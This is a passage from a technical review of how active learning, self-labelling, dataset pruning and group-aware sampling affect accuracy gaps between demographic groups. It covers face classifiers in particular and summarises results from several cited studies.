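Li and colleagues found this pattern in two experiments. In the first, models used census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, as about a third of the men and a tenth of the women did. The researchers supposed that the developer wanted to predict something like skill, which income understated for women. They created a second set of labels by changing the labels of randomly chosen women from "low" to "high" until the rates for men and women matched. Then they trained on the original labels, starting with five women and five men and adding one person at a time up to 200.

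Fair active learning, one of the methods tested, chooses examples based on their uncertainty and how much they are expected to reduce unfairness. Measured against the original labels, it was more accurate for women and the gap shrank as it collected data, but against the adjusted labels, it was less accurate for women and the gap grew.

The second experiment used 1,471 tweets. For each tweet, the researchers trained on the label from the annotator whose errors differed most between African American English and other tweets. For comparison, they used the majority vote of people who had been told to consider the context. With uncertainty sampling, the gap measured against the training labels shrank towards zero, while the gap measured against the majority-vote labels widened.

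Both experiments compared five selection methods. Uncertainty sampling was the fairest when judged by the biased labels but the least fair when judged by the better labels, so a developer who used the biased labels to choose a method would have picked the worst one for fairness.

Both experiments exaggerate the problem. In the first, the researchers built the mismatch into the labels, and in the second they chose the most biased annotator for each tweet. The results show that the measured gap can move in the opposite direction from the real one, but not how often this happens. Still, Ceccon and colleagues also found on other data that wrong labels did more harm than missing examples.

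No selection method in the study repaired the bias. Li and colleagues recommend examining how the labels were produced and which kind of bias a fairness method is meant to address. For faces, the risk is probably greatest for attributes that depend on judgement. For example, if a developer wants to predict people's real ages but trains on annotators' estimates of their ages, the model will learn any tendency the annotators have to misjudge the ages of a particular group.

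### A model that labels its own data

Developers sometimes stretch a labelling budget by training a model on its own labels, called pseudo-labels, for the photographs it is most confident about. This selects the opposite photographs from uncertainty sampling but creates a similar feedback loop, because a model that mistakes many women for men will add some of them to its training data as men.

In *Fairness Without Labels*, Dong, Manzano Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) tested a gender classifier on 2,504 face photographs, mostly of East Asian people and split equally between men and women. The original classifier correctly classified about 98% of the men and 49% of the women. They then let it label photographs from FairFace, a racially balanced dataset, without seeing FairFace's own labels.

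After each round of self-labelling, their fix, pseudo-balancing, keeps equal numbers of photographs that the model has labelled "man" and "woman". The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of versions that used only labels with at least 90% confidence. The last row shows accuracy after training on FairFace's real labels instead.

| Further training | Men | Women | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
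| None | 97.9 | 48.6 | 49.3 |
| Self-labelling without a quota | 97.4 | 54.1 | 43.2 |
| Self-labelling with a quota | 82.4 | 77.3 | 5.1 |
| Real labels | 95.4 | 79.7 | 15.7 |

Compared with the original classifier, the quota raised accuracy on women by 29 points, almost as much as real labels did, but it lowered accuracy on men by 16 points. Real labels did not lower accuracy on men, so they produced a better classifier for both genders, despite the larger gap.

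Without the quota, repeating the process seems to have widened the gap. After one round of self-labelling, the classifier classified 65% of the women correctly, and the gap was 28 points. The version that repeated the process ended with a gap of 43 points. This is consistent with the model's mistakes feeding back into its training, though other differences between the two versions may have contributed.

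The quota can also lower accuracy. When the pool contained only East Asian women, self-labelling correctly classified 75% of the women in the test without a quota but only 44% with one, fewer than the original classifier. A likely reason is that every "man" label in an all-female pool is wrong, so an equal quota makes half of the training labels wrong. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a second self-labelling method, which adjusts its confidence threshold for each gender, did better on the same pool with the quota (60%) than without it (36%).

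The results also varied in ways that are hard to explain. With the same quota and threshold, a smaller FairFace pool with exactly equal numbers of men and women gave 96% accuracy on men and 61% on women, whereas the accuracies in the table are nearly equal. A gender quota is a reasonable default when the developer knows the pool is roughly half women, but it needs testing against real labels.

### Pruning a dataset to informative examples

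Developers also shrink large datasets to save computing time, keeping the examples that score as informative. The scores resemble acquisition functions, but the examples are usually already labeled. If a score undervalues a group's examples, developers remove them from the training set, just as an acquisition function might never select them.

*DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) measured how several pruning methods affected each class in standard image datasets. One method, Dynamic Uncertainty, keeps the images whose predicted probability for the correct label varies most during training. In some tests it had the best average accuracy. But when it kept 10% of CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, it removed some classes entirely. It tended to remove the most images from the classes that a model trained on the full dataset classified least accurately.

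Light pruning seems much safer. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) compared models trained on all of ImageNet with models trained on 80% of it, using three pruning scores. Accuracy on each of the 1,000 classes stayed about the same, with a very small loss in the classes that were already hardest.

Vysogorets and colleagues propose keeping images from each class in proportion to the class's error rate, and choosing them at random within the class. Suppose two classes have 1,000 images each, and a model trained on all of them has an error rate of 10% on one class and 40% on the other. To keep 1,000 images in total, the method would choose 200 from the easier class and 800 from the harder one. Training on half of CIFAR-100 chosen this way gave a worst-class accuracy of 45.4%, compared with 35.8% for the full dataset, and lowered average accuracy by less than six points.

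Vysogorets and colleagues explain the trade-off with a simple model of two equally common classes spread along a line, one twice as widely as the other. A classifier divides the line at a single point. The point with the fewest errors overall gives error rates of 4.8% for the narrow class and 12.1% for the wide one. If the developer keeps twice as many examples of the wide class as of the narrow one, the point moves until both error rates are 9.1%, which raises the average error from about 8.5%.

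In the same model, discarding the most typical examples of each class hardly moves the dividing point, even though it removes more of the narrow class. The method therefore picks examples at random within each class instead of keeping the hardest ones. It also improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. To use it for demographic groups, a developer would need group labels and a reliable estimate of each group's error rate.

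Pruning can also strengthen or weaken a spurious correlation. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested five scores and five selection rules on ten datasets, including hair colour in CelebA. Scores based on a model's behaviour during training, such as its uncertainty, were often higher for examples that contradict the correlation, so keeping high-scoring examples can preserve these rare cases and keeping low-scoring ones can remove them. Scores based on distances between embeddings were nearly unrelated to the correlation on the more realistic datasets, so they were less likely to strengthen it by accident.

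When Dharmasiri and colleagues kept 10% of Waterbirds, models trained on different subsets had similar average accuracy but very different worst-group accuracy. Subsets with a weaker spurious correlation did not reliably improve worst-group accuracy. Very small subsets were particularly risky because a few typical examples can be enough for high average accuracy.

Removing near-duplicates can affect groups unequally. In *FairDeDup*, Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained models to match images to text using LAION-400M, a set of captioned web images. Removing half of the images with a standard method, which keeps only one from each set with similar embeddings, barely changed performance on ordinary benchmarks but increased differences between genders on tests that included FairFace. For skin tone and age, some differences grew and others shrank.

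If a developer prunes a face dataset this way, using a face recognition network to find duplicates, they will remove photographs of different people whenever the network falsely matches them. This will happen most often in the groups with the highest false match rates.

Slyman and colleagues changed how to choose which image to keep from each set of near-duplicates. Their method compares each image with text descriptions of 110 combinations of attributes such as age, gender and skin tone. It finds the description that the images kept so far match least, then keeps the near-duplicate that matches it best. It does this separately for each cluster of similar images, so that extra photographs of female nurses cannot make up for a lack of female doctors. In nearly every comparison, the resulting models had smaller differences between groups than models produced with the standard method, and they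 performed similarly on ordinary benchmarks.

### Unequal rates of positive predictions

Van Liebergen, Schaaphok and Sileno (2024), in *ReSGrAL*, studied a different kind of gap. They used 45,222 census records to predict high income, and measured unfairness as the difference between men's and women's rates of positive predictions, which is zero when a model satisfies demographic parity. They averaged their main results over 30 random splits of the data.

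Uncertainty sampling could widen the accuracy gap between demographic groups faster than it raised accuracy, and in some cases the gap exceeded the one in the full dataset. The gap widened in some subgroups and narrowed in others.

Their alternative, ReSGrAL, divides the pool into subgroups and runs active learning separately in each, so every round adds one example from each subgroup. They used 13 occupations as the subgroups because occupation is related to gender. After 200 labels, the difference was 0.175 with uncertainty sampling inside each subgroup and 0.275 with representative sampling from the whole pool, which picks records close to many others. This comparison changes both the score and the use of subgroups, so it does not isolate the effect of either. However, uncertainty sampling also produced a smaller difference when it chose within subgroups than when it did not, with similar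 accuracy.

A second version, Fair ReSGrAL, switches to choosing examples that reduce unfairness once a subgroup's difference passes a threshold, set at 0.3. It reduced the difference in the subgroups above the threshold, though not evenly. It ran in 20 seconds, compared with 2,000 for fair active learning.

These figures don't show whether the model was more accurate for men or for women. In these records, the rate of high incomes is about 20 percentage points higher for men than for women, so a perfect classifier would have a difference of about 0.2. The 0.175 from ReSGrAL is below that, and the 0.275 from representative sampling is above it. A model that predicted a low income for everybody would have a difference of zero, so some of the early rise may just reflect the model learning to predict income. Van Liebergen and colleagues would have had to report accuracy for men and women separately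 to show whether active learning widened the accuracy gap.

### Early checks

A developer can look for each of these problems during the first few rounds, before spending most of the budget.

| Problem | Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| A group is missing from the seed set | Record the group of every seed photograph, and label a random sample of the model's confident predictions | A group has few or no seed photographs, or the confident predictions are often wrong for it |
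| The score measures the wrong uncertainty | Compare each group's average score with its error rate on labelled photographs, and let annotators answer "can't tell" | The group with more errors has lower scores, or many selected photographs are unreadable |
| Labels are biased | Have a second, carefully instructed team relabel a sample from each group | The two teams disagree much more often about one group |
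| The model labels its own data | Check a random sample of its labels in every round | One group has more wrong labels, or its error rate rises between rounds |
| Pruning removes too much | Count what remains of each class and group, and train a comparison model on a random subset of the same size | A group's share falls sharply, or the random subset has better worst-group accuracy |
| Positive predictions differ between groups | Calculate the same difference from the true labels, and report accuracy by group | The model's difference is larger than the one in the true labels |

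Some of these checks need only small samples. If a model gives at least 90% confidence to 50 randomly chosen photographs of a group, it should be wrong about no more than five of them on average. In the smile example, it would be wrong about 25. Relabelling 200 photographs from each of two groups is enough to detect a large difference in label quality. If the two teams agree on 95% of one group's photographs and 85% of the other's, the ten-point difference has a sampling error of about six points either way.

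To check accuracy for each group, the developer needs to set aside a random test set before the first round. Photographs chosen by active learning cannot replace it. Uncertainty sampling would fill the test set with difficult cases from the groups it selects and leave out the groups it overlooks, so the measured accuracy gap could be very different from the real one.

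## What do selection methods that use group labels add?

Group labels let a developer direct labelling to the group with the most errors, instead of relying on an uncertainty score to find it. In two tests on face photographs, this worked better than collecting equal numbers from every group. On tabular data, some methods made results much more equal across groups, but mostly because of how they trained the model or which labels they left out.

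### Equal accuracy and demographic parity can conflict

These methods are designed for different kinds of equality. Min-max sampling and Slice Tuner are meant to give every group similar accuracy. *Fair Active Learning* (Anahideh, Asudeh and Thirumuruganathan, 2021) focuses mainly on demographic parity, which requires equal rates of positive predictions across groups.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men in a test set are smiling, and an initial smile detector misses many of the women's smiles. The developer can label more photographs of women or train the detector for demographic parity. The table shows invented results, with gaps in percentage points.

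| | Women called smiling | Men called smiling | Gap in positive rates | Accuracy, women | Accuracy, men | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detector | 500, of whom 450 are | 400, of whom 380 are | 10 | 80.0% | 96.0% | 16.0 |
| More labels for women | 600, of whom 576 are | 400, of whom 380 are | 20 | 95.2% | 96.0% | 0.8 |
| Trained for demographic parity | 400, of whom 380 are | 400, of whom 380 are | 0 | 76.0% | 96.0% | 20.0 |

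The extra labels nearly close the accuracy gap but double the gap in positive rates, because the detector now finds smiles it used to miss. Training for parity, meaning equal positive rates, narrows the gap in positive rates but widens the accuracy gap. Parity makes more sense when the recorded labels reflect past discrimination, as hiring records may. Equal accuracy is usually the better aim for something anyone can see in a photograph, such as a smile.

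### Sampling from the group that is doing worst

*Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness* (Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues, 2020) proposes a short loop that tries to minimize the highest loss of any group. Loss is the training penalty for wrong or low-confidence answers.

1. Measure the current model's average loss for each group on a fixed comparison set, in which every example has a group label.
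2. Draw a new labelled example from the group with the highest loss.
3. Adjust the model slightly to fit that example, then return to step 1.

The final model uses the average of the parameters from all the rounds.

The table shows a simplified version with three groups. The developer starts with 750 labelled photographs of group A, 200 of group B and 50 of group C, and adds 100 per round. Each group's percentage error rate follows an invented curve, 3 + 150/√n, where n is the number of labelled photographs from that group.

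| | Error, A | Error, B | Error, C | Next 100 labels go to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8.5 | 13.6 | 24.2 | C |
| After round 1 | 8.5 | 13.6 | 15.2 | C |
| After round 2 | 8.5 | 13.6 | 12.5 | B |
| After round 3 | 8.5 | 11.7 | 12.5 | C |
| After round 4 | 8.5 | 11.7 | 11.0 | |

The highest error rate falls from 24.2% to 11.7%. It would have been 14.1% if the developer had divided the 400 labels equally, and 20.9% if the labels had followed the groups' original shares.

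The loop can easily pick the wrong group when two groups have similar rates. In round 3, it chooses B because B's rate is 13.6% and C's is 12.5%. With 500 comparison photographs per group, each rate is uncertain by about three points either way, so a different sample of photographs could have led the loop to give those labels to C.

For simple models such as logistic regression, Abernethy and colleagues proved that the worst group's expected loss exceeds the lowest achievable value by at most *WL*/√*T* + 2*R*. *T* is the number of rounds, *W* limits how far the model's parameters can move, *L* limits how steeply the loss can change, and *R* is the error from measuring losses on a finite comparison set. Quadrupling the number of rounds halves the first term. Only a larger comparison set reduces *R*, which depends on the size of the smallest group. A second version of the method reweights all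 the groups in every round. Its first term shrinks in proportion to 1/*T*, but each round needs a full pass over the data.

The tests of min-max sampling used tabular data. One task was to predict from 101,766 hospital records whether patients would return to hospital, with patients grouped by age. Min-max sampling gave lower error than ordinary training for the two oldest groups. On two smaller datasets, the worst group's loss fell while the other groups' losses usually rose. Two earlier methods reached similar results but retrained the model in full every round, whereas min-max sampling makes one small adjustment. The developer can also draw a chosen proportion of examples from the whole population to protect average performance.

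Shekhar, Fields and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification*, tested sampling from the group with the lowest accuracy on UTKFace, a set of face photographs labelled with age, gender and ethnicity. A network predicted gender for people of five ethnicities and was least accurate for Asian people, who made up 14% of the photographs. Over ten runs, this method gave clearly higher worst-group accuracy than sampling equally from each ethnicity or sampling at random. Random sampling did especially badly when there were few labels.

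This is direct evidence that group labels can help a face classifier, though the photographs were already labeled, so the loop could draw from any ethnicity without extra labeling. On census records, random selection did about as well as worst-group sampling because the group with the lowest accuracy, white men, already made up 63% of the data.

If a method always samples the group with the highest measured loss, it can stop sampling a group whose measured loss is too low by luck, and then nothing corrects the estimate. In simulations by Shekhar and colleagues, this often led to the wrong mix of groups. Their method adds a bonus of *c*/√*N* to each group's measured loss, where *N* is the number of examples drawn from the group, so groups with few examples still get sampled. It also draws one example for training and one for measuring the loss each time, so half the budget goes to measurement.

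Second, some groups stop improving. On the census records, every selection method approached 80.5% worst-group accuracy, about the highest that logistic regression can reach for white men. Near that limit, labelling more white men wastes labels. Shekhar and colleagues therefore added a term that favours groups whose accuracy is still rising. In a simulation with one group that had stopped improving, worst-group accuracy stayed about the same and the other group's accuracy rose by four points.

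Danaee and colleagues used a less strict version of this rule on synthetic brain scans, with group weights that favour the lower-scoring group but don't limit selection to it.

### Dividing a budget with learning curves

Min-max sampling uses each group's current loss, while *Slice Tuner* (Tae and Whang, 2021) predicts how much that loss would fall with more data. Slice Tuner decides how many examples to buy from each group, but not which ones.

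For each slice *i*, it trains models on subsets of different sizes and fits a curve to the results. The predicted loss is *L*ᵢ = *b*ᵢ × (*n*ᵢ + *d*ᵢ)^(−*a*ᵢ), where *n*ᵢ is the number of examples in hand, *d*ᵢ is the number to buy, and *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ come from the fitted curve. The tool then chooses the purchases that minimise

sum of *L*ᵢ + λ × sum of max(0, *L*ᵢ/*A* − 1)

while spending the whole budget. *A* is the current average loss. If it is 0.50 and a plan would leave one slice at 0.60, that slice adds a penalty of 0.2λ. A slice at 0.40 adds none. A larger λ therefore gives more weight to equality. Each slice can have its own price. When Tae and Whang paid online workers to find face photographs, a photograph of an Indian woman took about 1.5 times as long to find as one of a Black man.

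Buying data for one slice can also change the loss on others. When Tae and Whang added only White men to UTKFace, the loss rose for most other slices but fell for White women. The tool therefore limits how far one purchase can change the ratio between the largest and smallest slices, then refits the curves. This also reduces the risk of relying on one bad forecast, as in Rolf and colleagues' pilot study.

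The tests on UTKFace used eight slices, one for each combination of two genders and four races, and a budget of 3,000. The table gives the average difference between each slice's loss and the overall loss, so lower values mean more equal losses. The results are averages of ten runs.

| Starting point | Before buying | Equal purchases | Purchases that even out slice sizes | Slice Tuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
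| Slices of equal size | 0.091 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
| Many slices with low loss | 0.117 | 0.095 | 0.090 | 0.078 |
| A large slice with high loss and a small one with low loss | 0.093 | 0.087 | 0.074 | 0.072 |

Slice Tuner also had the lowest overall loss each time, but it beat the better of the other two strategies by only 0.002 to 0.007. Its advantage in the last row is within the noise. The model was predicting race, so the label partly defined the slices. For a smile detector, race may have less effect on how much a photograph improves the model.

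The tool also needs labelled photographs for measurement. Tae and Whang set aside 500 per slice, 4,000 in total, which is more than the budget they were dividing. Computing time is a smaller problem. On a set of clothing images, fitting all the curves from the same training runs took about 31 minutes, compared with 5.6 hours for fitting each one separately, with similar results.

### Choosing each example for its effect on fairness

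Anahideh and colleagues score individual examples. Their formula is

score = α × entropy + (1 − α) × expected fall in unfairness

The method combines an entropy score, which measures how unsure the model is, with a fairness score, after putting both on the same scale. It weights entropy by α and fairness by 1 − α. Suppose one photograph scores 1.0 for entropy and 0.2 for fairness, and another scores 0.7 and 0.9. With α = 0.6, their totals are 0.68 and 0.78, so the method chooses the second photograph even though the model is more certain about it.

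The second part is hard to calculate because the label isn't known yet. The method tries each possible label, retrains the model with it, measures unfairness, and averages the results, weighted by the model's predicted probability of each label. In the test on COMPAS, a set of records about criminal defendants, the pool held about 3,500 people. With two possible labels each, choosing one person meant training about 7,000 models. Considering only the 64 people with the highest entropy reduces this to 128. For linear models, a shortcut avoids the retraining by using the covariance between each feature and group membership, but it reduces unfairness less.

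One method was tested with logistic regression on COMPAS and census records, starting with six labels and stopping at 200. Over 30 random splits of the data, it reduced unfairness substantially compared with random selection and uncertainty sampling, with similar accuracy. Training twice on examples whose labels turned out to help gave the best results.

The method did much worse in later tests in *FALCON* (Tae, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). One likely reason is that those tests started with up to several thousand labels, so a single new example could hardly change the model. If the labels are biased, the method can also reduce measured unfairness while real unfairness grows, as in Li and colleagues' experiments.

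FALCON works with several definitions of fairness. It first identifies which combination of group and label would help most. If the aim is demographic parity and the model gives women fewer positive predictions than men, FALCON looks for women whose true label is positive or men whose true label is negative. Because the true labels aren't known in advance, it has an example labeled and leaves it out of training if the label is the wrong one, an approach Tae and colleagues call trial and error.

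FALCON must also select how likely an example should be to have the wanted label. If the model gives a woman a 30% chance of smiling, her photo would be very useful for training if she were smiling, but she probably is not. FALCON has five policies, which choose examples whose predicted chance of the wanted label is closest to 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 70%. It picks among them with a multi-armed bandit, a method for choosing repeatedly between options whose rewards are unknown.

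The reward is the improvement in fairness on a validation set. After each batch, FALCON multiplies the weight of the policy it used by exp(γ × reward / (*K* × *q*)), where *K* is the number of policies and *q* was that policy's probability of being chosen. Dividing by *q* compensates for some policies being rarely chosen. Every policy keeps a probability of at least γ/*K*, because the best policy can change as the model learns. Neighbouring policies also receive half the reward.

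The table shows fairness scores on two tabular datasets after 4,000 labels. The score is one minus the difference between the groups' positive rates, so 1 is perfect parity.

| | Commuting time, by gender | Employment, by disability |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 0.212 | 0.248 |
| Uncertainty sampling | 0.138 | 0.274 |
| Fair Active Learning | 0.160 | 0.275 |
| Uncertainty sampling with trial and error | 0.887 | 0.630 |
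| Fair Active Learning with trial and error | 0.957 | 0.500 |
| FALCON | 0.966 | 0.645 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from leaving out unwanted labels, and the bandit adds a little more. On the commuting data, the simple version of trial and error left out about 2,900 of the 4,000 labels that the developer would have paid for. Accuracy fell by up to 12 percentage points across the experiments. This is predictable, because training on women with positive labels and leaving out those with negative ones teaches the model that positive labels are more common among women than they are. For example, a smile detector trained this way would label some unsmiling women as smiling.

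If the aim is equal accuracy, both positive and negative examples from the group with more errors are useful, so a developer has no reason to leave any out, and the strategy becomes much like min-max sampling. FALCON takes about two minutes to run on the commuting data, compared with 24 for Fair Active Learning.

### Very small budgets

With only a few hundred labels, a developer may not be able to measure a gap reliably. *Fair Active Learning in Low-Data Regimes*, by Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues, presents FARE, a method that uses some of the labels to measure the gap. It looks for the most accurate classifier for which the share of actual positive cases caught differs between two groups by no more than a chosen limit, ten percentage points in the paper.

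In each round, FARE trains ten classifiers on the labels so far, after randomly flipping about 10% of the labels for each one. Half of the next batch comes from examples on which these classifiers disagree, to improve accuracy. The other half comes equally from the two groups, to measure the gap between them. FARE also lowers the limit on the measured gap by 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of labels. With 400 labels, the limit drops from ten points to five, and with 100 labels, the measured gap must be zero.

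The researchers compared it with random selection followed by the same constrained training, and with Fair Active Learning. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, then the gap in percentage points, averaged over 100 runs.

| Data | FARE | Random selection, same training | Fair Active Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 83.1, gap 9.8 | 82.5, gap 10.0 | 83.2, gap 14.4 |
| Bank marketing | 81.5, gap 4.2 | 81.3, gap 4.7 | 81.3, gap 4.7 |
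| Credit risk | 66.8, gap 9.7 | 66.6, gap 10.4 | 67.2, gap 12.4 |
| Census income | 83.6, gap 6.5 | 83.1, gap 6.8 | 83.2, gap 10.2 |
| COMPAS | 64.3, gap 8.8 | 64.6, gap 9.9 | 66.6, gap 30.4 |
| Crime by community | 95.9, gap 5.5 | 95.0, gap 7.4 | 95.5, gap 6.6 |

Random selection came within half a point of the limit on every dataset, so most of the improvement in fairness came from the constrained training. FARE's selection raised accuracy by up to 0.9 points. On three datasets, random selection needed 1.4 to 2 times as many labels as FARE to reach the same accuracy. Selection matters more when one group is very rare. On synthetic data with one such group, the gap was 9.5 points with FARE and 12.3 points without its equal sampling from each group. FARE needs only modest computation, because the number of models it trains does not depend on the pool's size.

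### Balancing what appears alongside a group

A group can be common in a dataset and still appear mostly in a few settings. In COCO, a set of everyday photographs, men appear with sports equipment much more often than women do. *Does Data Repair Lead to Fair Models?* (Agarwal, Muku and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to choose images so that a group appears about equally often with each object. The method measures imbalance with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the counts divided by their mean. If 90 photographs of women show a kitchen and 10 show skis, the mean is 50, the standard deviation is 40 and the coefficient is 0.8. The algorithm repeatedly adds the image that makes this coefficient smallest. When true labels are missing, it uses the model's own predictions of which objects are present.

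A test on COCO compared this selection method with an earlier way of balancing men and women. For one network, bias amplification, the difference between the bias in the model and the bias in its data, fell from 10.4 to 2.3, and average precision rose slightly, from 48.2 to 48.9. Training against the bias instead of using this selection reduced amplification to 2.5 but lowered average precision to 43.7.

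They also tested the active learning version on CelebA faces. The network classified gender, and the algorithm balanced 39 other attributes, such as hair colour and glasses. The network detected women more precisely than it did with photographs chosen at random or by two other active learning methods, but it detected men slightly less precisely. This supports balancing attributes within groups as well as group sizes. However, balancing cannot add combinations that the pool lacks, and the balance worsened in their experiments as the rarer objects ran out.

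### When group labels are missing

The main objection to these methods is that developers often lack group labels, and in some places the law restricts keeping them. The methods differ in how much group information they need. Fair Active Learning, FALCON and FARE need group labels for the people in the pool before choosing among them. Min-max sampling needs group labels for its comparison set and a way to draw new examples from a chosen group. Slice Tuner needs a source that can supply examples from particular groups, such as workers asked to find photographs of Indian women.

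Selection methods can use group labels without the finished system having to know anyone's group. Abernethy and colleagues never gave the model group membership as an input. Shekhar and colleagues train one classifier for everybody because the group may be unknown when the system is in use, or the law may forbid using it.

A developer could use software to infer people's groups, though this works better for finding members of a group than for measuring accuracy gaps. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the pool and the software classifies both members and non-members correctly 81% of the time, the accuracy of Gong and colleagues' race classifier. Only about 18% of the people it flags would belong to the group, but that is still 3.7 times the rate from random selection. Annotators could confirm each person's group when they label the photograph.

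The same software would hide most of an accuracy gap. Suppose the model were 75% accurate for the group and 95% accurate for everyone else, and its mistakes were unrelated to the software's. Its accuracy would then be about 91% for the people the software flagged and 95% for the rest, so a 20-point gap would look like one of less than four. Min-max sampling with inferred groups could therefore overestimate the model's accuracy for the group and stop collecting data on it.

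Another option is to sort the photographs into clusters of similar embeddings and treat each cluster as a group. D-CALM does this for text, and ReSGrAL similarly uses occupation in place of gender. Clustering works only if the rare group falls mostly into a few clusters. Photographs of faces might instead cluster by lighting or pose, much as the radiology images in Alloula and colleagues' study separated mainly by procedure and camera view.

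The most practical compromise may be to record groups only for a small validation set of people who agree to share this information. The developer could then measure each group's accuracy after every round, while using uncertainty sampling to choose photographs without relying on group labels. Ng and colleagues' experiment on altered CelebA photographs suggests that this can work when only some pairings of gender and label are rare, but it may fail when the whole group is rare. If a group's accuracy on the validation set is still lower, the developer can then pay for group labels in the pool.

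## How are rare slices found in a large unlabelled pool, and how many labels does it take?

A team can find a rare slice with far fewer labels by searching the pool for images that resemble a few known examples, which is called mining. In one test on everyday photographs, labelling 2,000 images this way found about 950 examples of a typical rare concept, while random labelling would have found about four. But the search tends to return images like the ones it started from, so members of the slice who look different stay unlabelled. Most of the evidence comes from objects, street scenes and text, and the closest study on faces did not test the search separately from the rest of its method.

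### The arithmetic of a search

Suppose a team wants 2,000 photographs of a slice that makes up 1 in 200 of its pool. It must label 2,000 divided by the precision, which is the share of labelled photographs that belong to the slice. The last column assumes that three people judge each photograph.

| | Precision | Photographs to label | Judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labelling | 0.5% | 400,000 | 1,200,000 |
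| Weak search | 10% | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Moderate search | 40% | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Strong search | 80% | 2,500 | 7,500 |

Even the weak search avoids 380,000 labels, while doubling precision from 40% to 80% avoids only another 2,500. Once a search is moderately precise, the team usually gains more by finding a wider range of photographs.

Part of that range depends on recall, the share of the slice's members in the pool that the search finds. If recall is 50%, finding 2,000 members requires a pool that contains 4,000, which means 800,000 photographs.

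A search can find enough members of a rare slice and still return a skewed sample of them. Suppose a pool of a million photographs contains 5,000 members of the slice, of which 4,000 face the camera in good light and 1,000 are in profile, in shadow or wearing hats. A search that starts from a few well-lit portraits might return 1,950 well-lit faces and 50 of the harder ones. The harder photographs would make up 2.5% of the collection, compared with 20% of the slice. Random labelling that found 2,000 members would include about 400 of them. In Jo and colleagues' test on CelebA, a model trained only on blond men without glasses did much worse on blond men with glasses, so a skewed collection could reduce accuracy on the harder photographs.

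### Balancing resemblance and variety

The simplest search ranks the pool by similarity to a few known members of the slice, called the query set, and labels the top results. Many of those results may be near-copies. Submodular mutual information avoids this by scoring a whole batch of images together.

A score *f* for sets of images is submodular if it has diminishing returns, meaning that an image adds no more to a large set than to a smaller set contained in it. For example, *f* might measure how well a set represents the variety in the pool. The mutual information between a batch *A* and a query set *Q* is

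*I*(*A*; *Q*) = *f*(*A*) + *f*(*Q*) − *f*(*A* ∪ *Q*)

It is high when *A* and *Q* represent much the same images, because combining them then adds little. Different choices of *f* give different scores. The graph-cut version doubles the sum of all the similarities between batch images and query images. The facility-location version adds two parts:

- for each query image, its similarity to the closest image in the batch
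- for each batch image, its similarity to the closest query image

Suppose a team wants photographs of older women and has two query images, one of a woman with uncovered grey hair and one of a woman in a headscarf. The table gives invented similarities for three photographs in the pool.

| | Similarity to grey-haired woman | Similarity to woman in headscarf |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph A | 0.90 | 0.20 |
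| Photograph B | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Photograph C | 0.30 | 0.70 |

A greedy algorithm builds the batch by repeatedly adding the photograph that raises the score most. With the facility-location score, it starts with A, which scores 2.0 alone, against 1.9 for B and 1.7 for C. It then adds C, which raises the score by 1.2, against 0.85 for B, because C is the first photograph in the batch that closely matches the woman in the headscarf. With the graph-cut score it would choose A and B, since that score adds up similarities regardless of what the batch already contains.

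Trying every possible batch would take far too long, but for submodular scores that never fall when the batch grows, a batch chosen greedily is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score. The guarantee doesn't cover how many of the chosen photographs belong to the slice. If the embedding places two groups close together, a batch with a nearly perfect score could consist mostly of people outside the slice.

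The query set also limits the variety. With five query images, the first part of the facility-location score cannot exceed five, and a few good matches bring it close to that limit. After that, the algorithm adds the images closest to any query image. If no query image shows a woman in profile, the score does not favour profiles.

Kothawade, Kaushal and colleagues (2021) compared these scores in *Submodular Mutual Information for Targeted Data Subset Selection*, using small images of everyday objects (CIFAR-10) and handwritten digits (MNIST). They made two classes scarce in the training set, gave the search 10 examples of those classes for CIFAR-10 and 6 for MNIST, and labelled one batch of images, 400 for CIFAR-10 and 70 for MNIST. The table shows how many percentage points each method added to accuracy on the scarce classes, averaged over ten runs.

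| Selection method | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Uncertainty sampling | 4.0 | 7.6 |
| Uncertainty multiplied by similarity to the examples | 10.5 | 6.2 |
| Graph cut | 17.6 | 29.4 |
| Facility location | 20.2 | 34.4 |
| Log determinant | 26.5 | 28.0 |

The log-determinant method gives lower scores to images that resemble each other. Scores that combined resemblance with variety generally beat graph cut, though the log-determinant version did slightly worse than graph cut on MNIST. All three beat uncertainty sampling by a wide margin. However, object types and digits are probably much easier to pick out by their embeddings than demographic groups.

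### TALISMAN and rare objects in street scenes

*TALISMAN* (Kothawade, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) applied the same scores to object detection, in which a model draws a box around each object and names it. The problem it addressed resembles an accuracy gap between demographic groups. A detector trained on 5% of BDD100K, a large set of driving images, had an average precision of about 55% on cars and 9% on motorcycles. Average precision accounts for both missed objects and false detections.

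Each round of their method has four steps.

1. Train the detector on the labelled images.
2. Use the detector to compute embeddings for the marked objects in two to five query images and for the candidate regions in every unlabelled image.
3. Record the similarity between each query image and each unlabelled image, using the best-matching pair of regions.
4. Choose a batch with the greedy algorithm, pay people to label it, and return to step 1.

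Comparing regions matters because an embedding of the whole image can miss a small object. *MINER* (2026) studied searches for rare objects whose median size was 0.65% of the image, or a patch about 80 pixels across in a photograph 1,000 pixels square. Searches for faces in group photographs or crowd scenes would have the same problem, unlike searches through cropped portraits.

The method also needs little computation. With five query images and 70,000 training images, the table of similarities has at most 350,000 entries, whereas a table comparing every training image with every other would have 4.9 billion.

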